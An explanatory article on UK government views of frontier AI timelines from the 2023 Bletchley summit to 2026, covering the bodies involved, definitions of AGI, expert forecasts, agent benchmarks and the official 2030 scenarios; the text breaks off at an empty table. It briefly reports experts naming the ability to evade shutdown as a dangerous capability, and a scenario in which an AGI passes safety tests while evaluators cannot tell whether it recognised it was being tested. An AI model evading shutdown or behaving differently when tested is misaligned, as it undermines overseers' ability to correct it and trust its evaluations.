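# United Kingdom government views on frontier AI timelines, from Bletchley to 2026

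## The bodies that speak for the government and the terms they use

Frontier AI is the British government's name for the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Since around that time, ministers, officials and government scientists have published papers, scenarios, test results and speeches about where these models are heading. None of this amounts to a single official forecast, so anyone who wants to know what the government expected, and how soon, has to work from statements by several bodies with different jobs and degrees of authority.

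### Who speaks

Only ministers can commit the government. The prime minister and cabinet decide policy, and by convention every minister defends it in public. Officials and government scientists advise ministers and often publish their advice, but ministers can ignore it.

For most of the period the minister in charge of AI was the secretary of state at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Sunak announced the department on 7 February 2023 as part of a reorganisation of government (Dunton, 2023, *Sunak breaks up BEIS and ‘refocuses’ DCMS*). Its job, according to the UK government's *Making government deliver for the British people*, was to make Britain the place where scientists make great discoveries and entrepreneurs turn them into companies and products. Liz Kendall, the last technology secretary, kept that commercial aim, writing in her foreword to the one-year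 update of DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* that she wanted Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country. DSIT's ministers therefore had a reason to promote AI while they were also responsible for its risks.

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), headed by the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, Professor Dame Angela McLean, advises ministers on scientific evidence. It wrote one of the papers for the Bletchley summit and has produced two sets of official scenarios for AI in 2030, drawing each time on experts from universities and AI companies.

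A third body tests AI models. In 2023 the government set up the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small team meant to bring technical expertise into the state. That November it became the AI Safety Institute, and in February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI under both names). AISI is not a regulator, but it tests leading models before and after release and passes its findings to the developers, as the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) explains. It had examined more than 30 systems by late 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI therefore has some information about unreleased models that the rest of government does not.

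Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister on Monday 20 July 2026, as ABC7 Los Angeles reported in *Andy Burnham becomes UK's next prime minister after meeting with King Charles* (2026), and moved at once to abolish DSIT. That evening Jones (2026), in *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT*, reported that Jonathan Reynolds was back as business secretary with science added to his brief. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of 22 July, the Department for Business and Trade took on science and innovation and became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). Online safety and the Government Digital Service went to the culture department. AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and AISI all went to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. Some early coverage,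 including Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026), described the change as a merger of DSIT with the business department. That description is misleading for AI. Burnham also created an AI Taskforce at the centre of government, which is unrelated to the similarly named Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023.

Kanishka Narayan provides some continuity. He had been minister for AI and online safety since September 2025 (Hindustan Times, *Who is Kanishka Narayan?*, 2026) when he became the first AI minister to attend cabinet in July 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*, linked the promotion to Burnham's wider reorganisation. Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank, thinks the reorganisation is a mistake. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*,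 Dunlop argues that DSIT could consider AI alongside other technologies and digital government, whereas the AI minister now divides his time between two departments. The government published his speech of 12 October 2026 under the names of both the Cabinet Office and BIST, so a BIST label on an AI document from late 2026 does not mean that BIST runs AI strategy.

| Period | Prime minister | Ministers responsible for AI | Institutions |
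|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 to July 2024 | Rishi Sunak (Conservative, in office from October 2022) | Michelle Donelan, technology secretary | DSIT from 7 February 2023; Frontier AI Taskforce during 2023; AI Safety Institute from November 2023 |
| July 2024 to September 2025 | Keir Starmer (Labour) | Peter Kyle, technology secretary | DSIT; AI Security Institute (new name) from February 2025 |
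| September 2025 to July 2026 | Keir Starmer | Liz Kendall, technology secretary; Kanishka Narayan, minister for AI and online safety | DSIT; AI Security Institute |
| 20 July 2026 to December 2026 | Andy Burnham (Labour) | Kanishka Narayan, minister for AI, attending cabinet | Cabinet Office, with AI strategy and the AI Security Institute; AI Taskforce; BIST for science and innovation |

GO-Science advised all three prime ministers.

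### What the terms mean

The UK government defined frontier AI for the Bletchley summit in *Frontier AI*, the main discussion paper for the meeting. The term covers highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed "today's most advanced models". It excludes powerful systems with a single skill, such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. Because the definition refers to "today's" models, the standard rises as models improve. GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT, was at the frontier in October 2023, but a model of the same ability would be nowhere near it in 2026. A prediction about "frontier AI in 2030" therefore refers to whichever models are most advanced in 2030, and it tells the reader little unless the speaker also names an ability.

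In this field, a timeline is an expectation about when AI will reach a stated level of capability. It needs both a level and a date, so a minister who only calls progress "rapid" has not given a timeline.

Official definitions differ for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the level people most often have in mind. GO-Science's glossary to *Future risks of frontier AI*, the UK government's own paper for the summit, defined AGI as a machine's ability to achieve "human-level or higher performance across most cognitive tasks". The definition from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, is stricter. Its *Glossary of terms* describes AGI as a hypothetical stage at which a system can equal or surpass human cognitive abilities "across any task". A model that beat people at law, mathematics and programming but could not learn a new job over several months, as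 an employee does, might well be AGI under GO-Science's definition but would not be under the ICO's. A single lasting weakness could therefore mean that the ICO's definition was met years after GO-Science's.

Other official texts avoid defining AGI directly. The main Bletchley paper has no glossary entry for it. Its nearest equivalent is an autonomous agent that does most economically valuable tasks better than human experts, whereas GO-Science set the bar at ordinary human level. AISI wrote in 2025 of capabilities "widely acknowledged as" AGI, a standard that depends on general agreement and can't be tested in a laboratory. GO-Science warned in 2023 that because experts define AGI differently, they would probably also dispute whether any given system had reached it. It preferred to write about particular capabilities and the risks they bring. Official sources that give different dates for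 AGI may therefore mean different things by it.

Superintelligence is a higher level still, at which AI far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Ministers have used the word without defining it, as when Narayan spoke in October 2026 of crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence" (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). The closest thing to an official description is the top of the capability scale in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). At that level, AI outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities, but the margin is "substantial" only in fields where answers are easy to check, such as programming.

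GO-Science uses "take-off" to mean a rapid acceleration in AI progress. In its take-off scenario, the automation of AI research causes this acceleration, as AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same work faster. AGI could arrive without a take-off, after years of steady improvement. A take-off could also begin before AGI, if AI became very good at AI research while it was still poor at many other tasks.

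### Five kinds of statement about the future

Official documents contain at least five kinds of statement that a hurried reader could take for a government prediction. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of statement | Invented example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast with a date | "AI will do most office work as well as an expert by the end of 2031." | The end of 2031 arrives and AI cannot |
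| Range of expert opinion | "The twelve researchers we interviewed gave dates from 2028 to 2060, and two said never." | The interviewers misheard, or chose an unrepresentative twelve |
| Scenario without a probability | "In this version of 2032, robots staff most warehouses and unemployment has doubled." | The story contradicts itself, or no expert finds it plausible |
| Measured trend | "The longest repair job that the models can finish has doubled every five months since 2025." | Someone repeats the measurement and gets another answer |
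| Planning assumption | "Departments should budget as if AI will handle half of all benefit claims by 2030." | It turns out wasteful, or leaves departments unprepared |

Only a forecast commits the speaker to a view of what will happen and when. British officials have made few forecasts, and GO-Science explained in *Future risks of frontier AI* why it distrusts numerical ones. It argued that quantitative forecasting is a limited tool because it rests on assumptions about the future, often draws on a narrow pool of experts and has a record of both overestimating and underestimating technology. A forecaster's model may also leave out law, company culture and public acceptance, which affect what happens.

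When GO-Science asked its advisers in 2023 when AGI might arrive, their answers ranged from 2025 to never. This range describes the advisers' opinions, and no government view follows from it. Taking the midpoint would not help, because the advisers at either end disagree about how AI works, and perhaps none of them expects AGI around a middle date.

A scenario is a plausible and internally consistent story about the future, which policymakers use to test whether their plans would work in it. GO-Science builds its scenarios from critical uncertainties, which are important factors whose outcomes could vary widely, such as how fast capabilities improve or how far countries cooperate. It treats the likelihood of each 2026 scenario as outside its scope. It also leaves out anything the British government might do in response, so that departments can test their policies against the scenarios. Because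 governments do respond, the scenarios are unlikely to come true as written, even if the technology develops exactly as described.

Measured trends describe past performance. GO-Science cites one from METR, an American research organisation that measures the time horizon of AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, where length means the time a skilled person needs. For software tasks at a success rate of around 50%, the time horizon rose roughly 180-fold, from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. A timeline based on this trend assumes that the trend will continue and that success on software tasks carries over to other work. GO-Science warns against the second assumption because the measure is specific to its tasks and allows for frequent failure.

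A department may adopt a planning assumption about an outcome it thinks unlikely because being unprepared would do too much harm. For example, the government's 2025 factsheet on AISI's testing lists preparing for "the possibility of rapid transformative impacts" of AI among the government's actions. Ministers who prepare for this possibility have judged it serious but have not necessarily predicted it.

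One document can mix several kinds of statement. In her foreword to the 2026 scenarios, McLean says that they are not predictions and, a sentence later, that AI will clearly have a profound impact by 2030. The second statement is a vague forecast. She also hopes that departments will use the scenarios as a "shared baseline" for long-term thinking. Although that sounds like a planning assumption, the five scenarios range from a slowdown to a take-off. A department that follows the advice will test its plans against all five and has no instruction to budget for any one of them.

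### "Not a statement of government policy"

Many of the most informative papers open with that sentence or one very like it. GO-Science put it at the top of its Bletchley paper and repeated it on page after page of the PDF of its 2026 scenarios. According to a longer version in the main Bletchley paper, the text represents neither a policy position of His Majesty's Government nor the views of the outside experts who reviewed it. The web page for the UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023) describes it as a paper written to inform discussion at the summit.

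Policy is what a government has decided to do, so the disclaimer means that ministers have not adopted the paper's contents as decisions. Nobody can hold them to it in Parliament or infer a coming law from it. The disclaimer leaves open whether ministers think the contents are true. Its scope is narrow, since a few paragraphs later the Bletchley paper says that "the UK government believes" AI risk needs more research. The government also treated the paper as its own work. In *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, it announced that it was officially publishing a report that drew on intelligence assessments. GO-Science thanked officials from the Cabinet Office, the Treasury, the Ministry of Defence and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, among others, for help with its companion paper.

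A paper with this disclaimer is good evidence of what advisers had shown ministers by a given date and which futures officials thought serious enough to prepare for. The evidence is stronger if departments later used the paper, and McLean reports that departments across government have used the first scenarios to stress-test policies. But the paper is weak evidence that any minister agreed with it. Showing agreement requires more, such as a speech that repeats the paper's claim, or spending or legislation that makes sense only if ministers believed it. A paper may also report views held by people outside government, as when the Bletchley paper mentions companies that think they may build highly capable general-purpose agents this decade.

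The dates on these papers can also mislead. GO-Science developed its first scenarios in 2023, but the government did not publish the full report until 28 April 2025. The online copy of *Future risks of frontier AI* gives that same date as its latest update, although it covers the technology only up to October 2023. A reader who relied on the April date would place the paper's expectations eighteen months too late, after a change of government.

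## What experts told the government in 2023

On 26 October 2023, the week before the Bletchley summit, Rishi Sunak gave a speech on AI and his government published three accompanying papers, which it presented as a single report: a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, a longer paper by GO-Science on future risks, and a short assessment of the security risks of generative AI up to 2025. The papers record what outside experts were telling British officials about timelines in the months before the summit.

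### Whom officials asked

The UK government first published the discussion paper as *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023). Eight outside reviewers with differing views on AI commented on it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had come to fear that people could lose control of advanced systems. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, is a well-known critic of exaggerated claims for AI. Their comments don't imply that they endorsed the paper. It repeatedly presents both camps' views side by side, which was likely given that both men reviewed it.

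GO-Science consulted more widely for the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*. Its staff spoke to more than 50 experts between April and September 2023, "often with unreasonable deadlines", as they admitted. The acknowledgements name 50 people, including Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. Around half of the 50 worked at British universities, and several of those were clinicians who study AI in medicine. Fifteen worked for companies that develop AI, including seven at Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, and one each at its American rivals OpenAI and Anthropic. John McDermid of the University of York helped with both this consultation and the review of the discussion paper.

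### The dates they gave

The discussion paper's main passage on timelines concerns general-purpose agents that could do most economically valuable work better than human experts. The UK government reported that in some surveys of published machine learning researchers, the median respondent put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2035 at more than 10%. Forecasts based on trends in computing costs and research growth sometimes gave a similar figure. Officials added that "many, if not most, other researchers" did not expect AI to match human performance in general within twenty years (by 2043).

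The same person could hold both of these views, although the word "other" makes them sound like the positions of two opposed camps. A researcher who gives a 12% chance by 2035 thinks that AI will probably not have reached human level by then, and may well think the same about 2043. The evidence for the sceptical statement is also weak. Officials cited a survey of researchers who work on language processing and a magazine essay by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, but an essay by one prominent sceptic can't establish what most researchers believe. In the same statement, officials wrote that these researchers do not regard human-level AI as a concern, which is a separate question from when it will arrive.

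The surveys behind the 10% figure, the most precise number in the discussion paper, have weaknesses that officials set out in a footnote. The three surveys had 406, 296 and 734 respondents, and at least four in five of the researchers invited did not reply. Two of the survey teams checked whether the people who replied differed from those who didn't and found no significant bias, though officials noted that unmeasured differences could remain. All three surveys also predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which made governments pay attention to AI.

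GO-Science reported a wider range of dates. In surveys from 2011 to 2022, the estimated date for a 50% chance of human-level AI ranged from 2040 to 2068, while some public surveys and prediction websites expected AGI much sooner. The experts GO-Science consulted expected the first AGI anywhere from 2025 to 2070, or never. Several people at frontier laboratories thought "some form of AGI" was possible within 5 to 10 years (2028 to 2033).

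| Who gave the date | Level of AI | Date | How firm the claim was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median respondent in some surveys of machine learning researchers | Human-level machine intelligence | By 2035 | More than a 10% chance |
| "Many, if not most, other researchers" | AI that generally matches human performance | Not by 2043 | Not expected; no probability |
| Surveys from 2011 to 2022 | Human-level AI | 2040 to 2068 | 50% chance |
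| Experts whom GO-Science consulted | A first AGI | 2025 to 2070, or never | Individual estimates; no probability |
| Several people at frontier laboratories | Some form of AGI | 2028 to 2033 | "A possibility" |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from wording. Someone at a laboratory who called AGI "a possibility" by 2033 may have meant a 10% chance, which would match the median survey respondent's view. Wording matters just as much when officials pass on a number. British intelligence analysts use a yardstick that ties phrases to probabilities, which GO-Science printed at the back of its paper. On that yardstick, 10% to 20% is "highly unlikely". An official could therefore fairly describe a 15% chance by 2035 as either highly unlikely or too large to ignore.

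The range from 2025 to never is especially sensitive to which experts were asked, because the most extreme answers set its ends. Asking more experts could only widen it or leave it unchanged. GO-Science did not publish how many people gave a date or how the answers clustered, so readers can't tell whether one person or fifteen said 2025. It stated in a note that it did not claim its sample was representative and offered the range only to show how uncertain experts were, which the range does.

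GO-Science's main concern about expert predictions was conflicts of interest. It noted that many of those who said AGI was imminent stood to gain commercially, because a reputation for powerful models attracts investors and a large user base supplies valuable data. It judged these incentives "highly likely" to influence what people in the industry said in private as well as in public. The warning must therefore also apply to what company staff told GO-Science.

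Discounting everything the companies said would also have been a mistake. GO-Science acknowledged that their staff might know more about the timing and abilities of the next generation of models, whereas independent experts generally could not examine how the systems worked. Ministers in 2023 therefore had to choose between well-informed people with a motive to exaggerate and more disinterested people who had seen less. More interviews would not have solved this problem, which was a good reason for the state to test models itself, as it began to do that year.

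The experts GO-Science consulted thought, on balance, that open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, would not catch up with those of the leading laboratories. They also agreed to some extent on which future abilities would be the most dangerous, including the ability to evade shutdown, but not on when these might appear.

### Whether progress would last

Officials were more confident about the next few years than about AGI. The UK government's discussion paper stated that rapid progress would probably continue for several years because that progress had several sources. The computing power used to train AI systems had grown by a factor of 55 million in a decade. Developers were roughly tripling their spending on it each year, and the hardware was getting about 30% cheaper annually. Training datasets were growing by more than half each year. Better algorithms roughly halved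 the computing power needed for a given result every year. Developers also kept finding cheap ways to improve a model after its initial training, such as giving it a calculator or a web browser. If one of these sources stopped, officials argued, the others could keep progress going.

That argument is sound if the sources are independent, but they are not fully independent. Chips, data and researchers all cost money, so a loss of confidence among investors would hit all three at once. The discussion paper itself attributed most of the growth in computing power to higher spending.

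Money was also the main reason for doubt about the years after 2030. Officials started from a reported $50 million for the computing power used to train GPT-4, assumed that spending would keep tripling every year for seven years, and arrived at $150 billion for a single training run. (Seven triplings strictly give about $110 billion.) The paper also mentions a claim by OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, but at that growth rate, doubling the starting figure would bring the same bill forward by only about eight months. Developers would also need high-quality data beyond what they could easily take from the internet.

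Officials wrote that keeping up the pace of progress would probably require new approaches, but they did not conclude that progress would stop in 2030. They added that better algorithms might mean computing power was no longer the limit. If algorithms kept halving the computing power needed every year, a result achieved in 2023 would need less than a hundredth as much by 2030. Officials also mentioned that AI might speed up AI research.

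The experts GO-Science consulted held two broad views on whether this route led to AGI. Some thought that more computing power, data and money would continue to produce the necessary breakthroughs with existing model designs. Others thought that scaling up was bound to reach its limits, and that keeping up the pace of progress would take significant advances in model design and algorithms as well as better hardware. Some were in between. All the experts set aside outside intervention, such as new laws.

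GO-Science then named four developments, any one of which might make the laboratories' approach falter:

- a shortage of computing power, even at the frontier laboratories
- a plateau in the scaling laws, the observed regularities by which models improve as developers add computing power and data
- a shortage of high-quality training data
- slower or lower adoption of AI than the companies expected

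GO-Science cited an estimate that demand for high-quality language data would exceed supply by 2026, though the experts did not expect data or computing power to constrain the next generation of models. Unlike the other three, slow adoption has no direct effect on what a model can do, but a company that can't sell its models will struggle to pay for bigger ones. That makes slow adoption the most likely of the four to weaken several sources of progress at once.

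This list was more useful to a government than the range of dates for AGI, which ran from 2025 to never. Officials could track chip supplies, benchmark results, data and sales each year, and revise their expectations if one of these trends changed.

### Whether AGI was the right question

GO-Science doubted that the debate about AGI was worth having. It argued that a model's risks and opportunities depend on what it can do and how people use it, not on how many tasks it can do as well as a human. A future model might be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so few would call it AGI, but it could still be dangerous. GO-Science therefore organised its paper around capabilities.

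Events have supported the argument as it applies to misuse. On its page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, a leading model of November 2026, Anthropic says the model's abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology are advanced enough that someone could misuse them to carry out wide-reaching cyberattacks or build dangerous bioweapons, so it blocks or limits the model's help in those areas. Yet the model still fails more than half of the projects in a test of ordinary freelance work, so it would be hard to call it human-level at most cognitive tasks. A government that waited for AGI before worrying about hacking or bioweapons would have acted too late.

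The argument is weaker for employment, where the breadth of AI's abilities matters a great deal. Programmers could retrain for other office work if AI became better than people at programming and little else, but they would have far fewer alternatives if it reached human level at most cognitive tasks. A minister responsible for jobs or benefits therefore has good reason to ask when AI might become that general, even if the threshold is blurred.

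GO-Science also had trouble avoiding the concept of AGI. It listed what future systems would need to become more generally capable, including better memory, planning and accuracy, more autonomy, a better grasp of the physical world and some ability to improve themselves after release. It noted that most definitions of AGI would require the same abilities. Monitoring these abilities individually is more practical than arguing about how to define AGI, but GO-Science gave little guidance on when they would arrive. It expected companies to release systems with better planning and memory before 2024, but reported that experts disagreed on when particular capabilities would emerge. A department that followed this advice would have stopped asking when AGI would arrive and would have had little basis for planning more than a few months ahead.

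### Predictions up to 2025

The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* is the shortest of the three papers and contains the most checkable predictions. It looks only about 18 months ahead, excludes military uses and expresses many of its judgements in the terms of the probability yardstick used by intelligence analysts.

| Judgement | Phrase used | Probability on the yardstick |
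|---|---|---|
| Developers will release larger and better language models | "Almost certainly" | 95–100% |
| Criminals will adopt generative AI as fast as the general population | "Highly likely" | 80–90% |
| Generative AI will speed up some related technologies, such as quantum computing and biotechnology | "Realistic possibility" | 40–50% |
| The pace of technological development will slow | "Unlikely" | 25–35% |
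| Generative AI will fully automate computer hacking | "Unlikely" | 25–35% |
| Open-source models will be more capable than the leading commercial ones | "Highly unlikely" | 10–20% |

On the yardstick, "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025" means that officials saw a roughly three in ten chance of AI hacking computers without human help within about two years, although most readers would take the phrase as reassurance. Officials also saw about a three in ten chance that progress would slow.

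Other predictions cannot be checked. Officials wrote that synthetic media "could" make up a large proportion of online content by 2026, but the yardstick does not include "could". They expected generative AI to amplify existing risks more than it created new ones, but did not explain how to compare the two. "By 2025" is also unclear, since it might mean the start or end of the year, and 18 months from October 2023 ends in April 2025.

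It is hard to tell how much officials relied on intelligence. They listed their sources in one sentence as existing and new research, intelligence assessments, expert insights and open sources, without indicating which judgements relied on secret material. Intelligence could plausibly have helped with the passages on criminals and terrorists. There is no sign that it gave the government special knowledge of how the technology would develop, and officials conceded it was "highly likely" that governments would not have full insight into private companies' progress. On AGI, they reported only that experts disagreed about whether generative AI was a step towards it.

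Officials thought progress was unlikely to slow, but were unsure how far better models would lead to significantly better practical applications by 2025. Both judgements have held up well. Models kept improving, but a test of freelance work in October 2025 showed that their practical applications had not improved as much.

### From stuck agents to finished projects

In 2023 both long papers described AI agents as close to useless for serious work. An agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal without a person directing each step. The best-known example was AutoGPT, which used GPT-4 to divide a goal into smaller tasks and work through them. The UK government's discussion paper reported that agents struggled with most tasks, often got stuck in loops and could not correct their own mistakes. In one evaluation it cited, four agents were inconsistent when asked to list the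 top ten BBC news stories, and failed to find out who a company had recently hired. GO-Science contrasted an unverified blog post about AutoGPT building an app with other users' complaints that the program often went round in circles. It expected more capable agents to require substantial research, including on planning, memory and self-correction. The discussion paper noted that several leading companies thought they might build highly capable general-purpose agents this decade, but officials gave no date of their own.

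*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gave the agents of two years later a much harder test. It used 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design, game development and data analysis, most of them bought from professionals on the hiring platform Upwork. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the largest had taken more than 100 hours. Each agent received the client's brief and files and had to produce the finished work. Trained human evaluators then compared the agent's work with the professional's. An agent passed a project only if its work was at least as good and a reasonable client would have accepted it. The best agent passed 2.5% of the projects, or about six.

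By that measure, agents in October 2025 could still do very little of the work that people pay freelancers to do, although Mazeika and colleagues noted that AI had made rapid progress on tests of knowledge and reasoning. An expert who predicted in 2023 that AGI would arrive in 2025 was too early.

The scores then rose quickly. In July 2026 the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The results table on Anthropic's product page lists it at 41.3%, the intermediate version, Claude Fable 5.1, at 17.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%.

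| Date | Best score in the comparison | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | Manus |
| July 2026 | 16.1% | Claude Fable 5 |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | Claude Fable 5.2 |

The best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, but not all of the rise came from better models. According to 新智元, the July tests added a second agent that acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent faulty work back until it was satisfied or the money ran out. Claude Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for its rivals. The evaluators got through only 218 of the 240 projects, but if it had failed the other 22, its score would still have been 14.6%.

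The second agent had much of what officials had found missing in 2023. GO-Science had listed self-correction among the necessary advances, and officials had suggested in the discussion paper that better supporting software might help agents notice and fix their own errors. They did not say how soon agents would be able to do so.

The index is a limited measure of human-level AI. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work and any project that required dealing with a client or other people, which are a large part of most jobs, so the index may overstate how much of a typical job AI can do. They also left out back-end programming, because evaluators could not easily judge it on their platform. AI was already fairly good at software, so the index may understate what it can do for a programmer.

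Another test from late 2026 had less favourable results. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, tried the leading models on its own staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best two models met about two-thirds of the requirements on average. Work of that standard may save a colleague several hours, but somebody still has to finish it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models in a later round, including Claude Fable 5.2, reached the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

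The discussion paper's forecast of several more years of rapid progress has held up so far. None of the four obstacles GO-Science identified had stopped that progress by November 2026, the year in which high-quality language data was expected to run short. This does not settle the argument between the two views on scaling, because the laboratories were already both building bigger models and looking for better algorithms in 2023, and progress since then could have come from either.

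Most of the AGI forecasts are still unresolved. Frontier laboratory staff who suggested 2028 to 2033 may still be wrong, since AI could stall on work that involves clients, colleagues and months of accumulated knowledge. But the results of 2026 make their estimate look more plausible than it did in 2023, and make the view that AI would not match people in general before 2043 look harder to defend. GO-Science was right that company staff had a motive to exaggerate, but a minister who ignored them for that reason would probably have been less prepared for 2026 than one who took them seriously.

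## The two sets of official scenarios for 2030

The experts whom GO-Science consulted in 2023 gave dates for AGI ranging from 2025 to never, which was too wide a range for any department to plan around. GO-Science therefore used the same consultation to write five scenarios for AI in 2030, so that departments could test their plans without first agreeing on a date for AGI. It published five new scenarios in June 2026. Because both sets describe 2030, comparing them shows how the futures that officials took seriously changed in under three years.

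### From 32 combinations to five

GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) contains the first set and explains the method. Officials started with 27 open questions, such as whether developers would run short of computing power and how the public would feel about AI. They grouped these into five critical uncertainties:

- capability, or what AI systems can do
- ownership, access and constraints, or who controls the systems, who can use them and what limits their supply
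- safety, or whether the systems behave as people intend
- the level and distribution of use
- the geopolitical context, especially how far countries cooperate

Officials wrote down two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030 for each of the five uncertainties, which gives 32 combinations. For capability, the low outcome is AI that improves gradually and only responds to requests, under human oversight. The high outcome is an "initial AGI" that can act without human input, including in the physical world, and can set its own goals.

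Officials then checked every pair of extremes for outcomes that could hardly occur together. Ruling out one pair removes eight of the 32 combinations, because the other three uncertainties have two extremes each. Thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted to narrow them to five that were "diverse and interesting" enough. Officials wrote a full narrative for each, scoring each uncertainty from 1 to 5 instead of using the two extremes.

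Because the experts voted for variety, the scenarios don't each have a one-in-five chance of coming true. If two of the five end badly, readers can't infer from that whether the chance of a bad outcome is 4%, 40% or 90%.

GO-Science left British policy out of the first set because departments could not use a scenario that already assumed, for example, a licensing law for AI developers to see what such a law would change. This made the set gloomy, because most of the experts thought good outcomes would need government action. GO-Science therefore excluded any future that was "largely benign or favourable".

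Other governments act in the scenarios, and in one case Britain seems to as well. In a hopeful scenario from 2026 by the Government Office for Science, allies "including the EU and Five Eyes nations" agree on safety standards for the most capable systems. Britain belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, so a department using this scenario to test a policy on international standards would find part of the policy already in place.

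GO-Science gives no likelihoods because AI involves what it calls deep uncertainty, in which nobody knows even the range of possible outcomes. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from records of earlier fires, but no such records exist for AGI. On this view, a probability would falsely imply knowledge, and a department doesn't need one to learn where its plan would fail.

### The first set, written in 2023

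Sources give different dates for the first set. The cover of the first set's PDF, from the Government Office for Science, is dated January 2024. The contents page of the office's 2026 PDF refers to an "April 2024 report", but the web version gives April 2025. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) dates the first set's publication to 2023.

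The change log on the UK government's web page shows that the page went up on 25 October 2023 and that officials added the full scenarios report eighteen months later, on 28 April 2025. Global Government Forum was partly right, because the government had included short versions of the five scenarios in GO-Science's Bletchley paper and promised that the full report would follow "shortly". The date "April 2024" appears to be a mistake.

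A high access score means that many people and companies can obtain and adapt the best systems, and a high safety score means that systems are safer.

| First set, from least to most capable AI | Capability | Safety | Access | Cooperation between countries | Level of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
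| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", open-source developers combine several narrow systems into highly capable agents in the late 2020s. The big companies catch up within a few weeks, but by then criminals and hostile states also have the tools. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", specialised, reliable systems put people out of work in accounting, IT and transport, without any AGI. GO-Science used this scenario to show that AI could do serious economic damage while working as its operators intended. In the "Wild West" scenario, moderately capable systems from many countries lead to widespread fraud and disinformation.

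Advanced AI on a Knife Edge is the scenario most relevant to timelines. In it, a large company announces shortly before 2030 that it has built an AGI, and the evidence seems to support the claim. The system can work on one task for days or weeks and can complete almost any task without specific training. It passes the agreed safety tests, but the evaluators cannot tell whether it is safe or has recognised that it is being tested. GO-Science recorded that some experts found such outcomes implausible by 2030, while others thought the scenario plausible enough to plan for.

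AI Disappoints is the scenario with the least capable systems. In 2030 they still make factual mistakes, struggle with multi-step tasks and usually need close supervision. Investors have moved their money to fusion energy and quantum computing. When a research company showed the five scenarios to 32 members of the public, they preferred this one. One participant liked it because "society is still here, and jobs are still here".

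Two of the scenarios conflict with the combinations the experts had thought most coherent. The experts expected highly capable AI to be less safe, because safety measures tend to lag behind, yet the Knife Edge scenario scores 5 for capability and 4 for safety. They also expected slow progress to widen access by letting open-source developers catch up, yet AI Disappoints scores 1 for access. That score is hard to explain, because open-source developers have room to catch up in the scenario's narrative. GO-Science had removed only the combinations that seemed particularly implausible, so some that the experts found unnatural remained.

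GO-Science left superintelligence out of the five scenarios. It described an AI that repeatedly improves itself until it exceeds all humans at all tasks, and classed this as a "wildcard", meaning an outcome that was possible but not likely by 2030. This was a vague judgement of likelihood, but it shows that officials in 2023 were not ready to treat superintelligence as a main planning case.

### The second set, published in June 2026

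The Government Office for Science worked with AISI and DSIT on the second set. Thirteen government bodies took part in its workshops, including the Treasury, the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence. Outside experts who reviewed or advised on the work included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, the Oxford computer scientist Mike Wooldridge and the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle.

GO-Science kept the method and most of the uncertainties. It made labour displacement a sixth uncertainty because a firm may use AI everywhere and still keep its staff. It also moved limits on computing power and data under capability, which they affect most directly.

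The larger change is that GO-Science grouped the new scenarios by the speed of progress. By 2030 progress has slowed, continued or taken off.

| | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress takes off |
|---|---|---|---|
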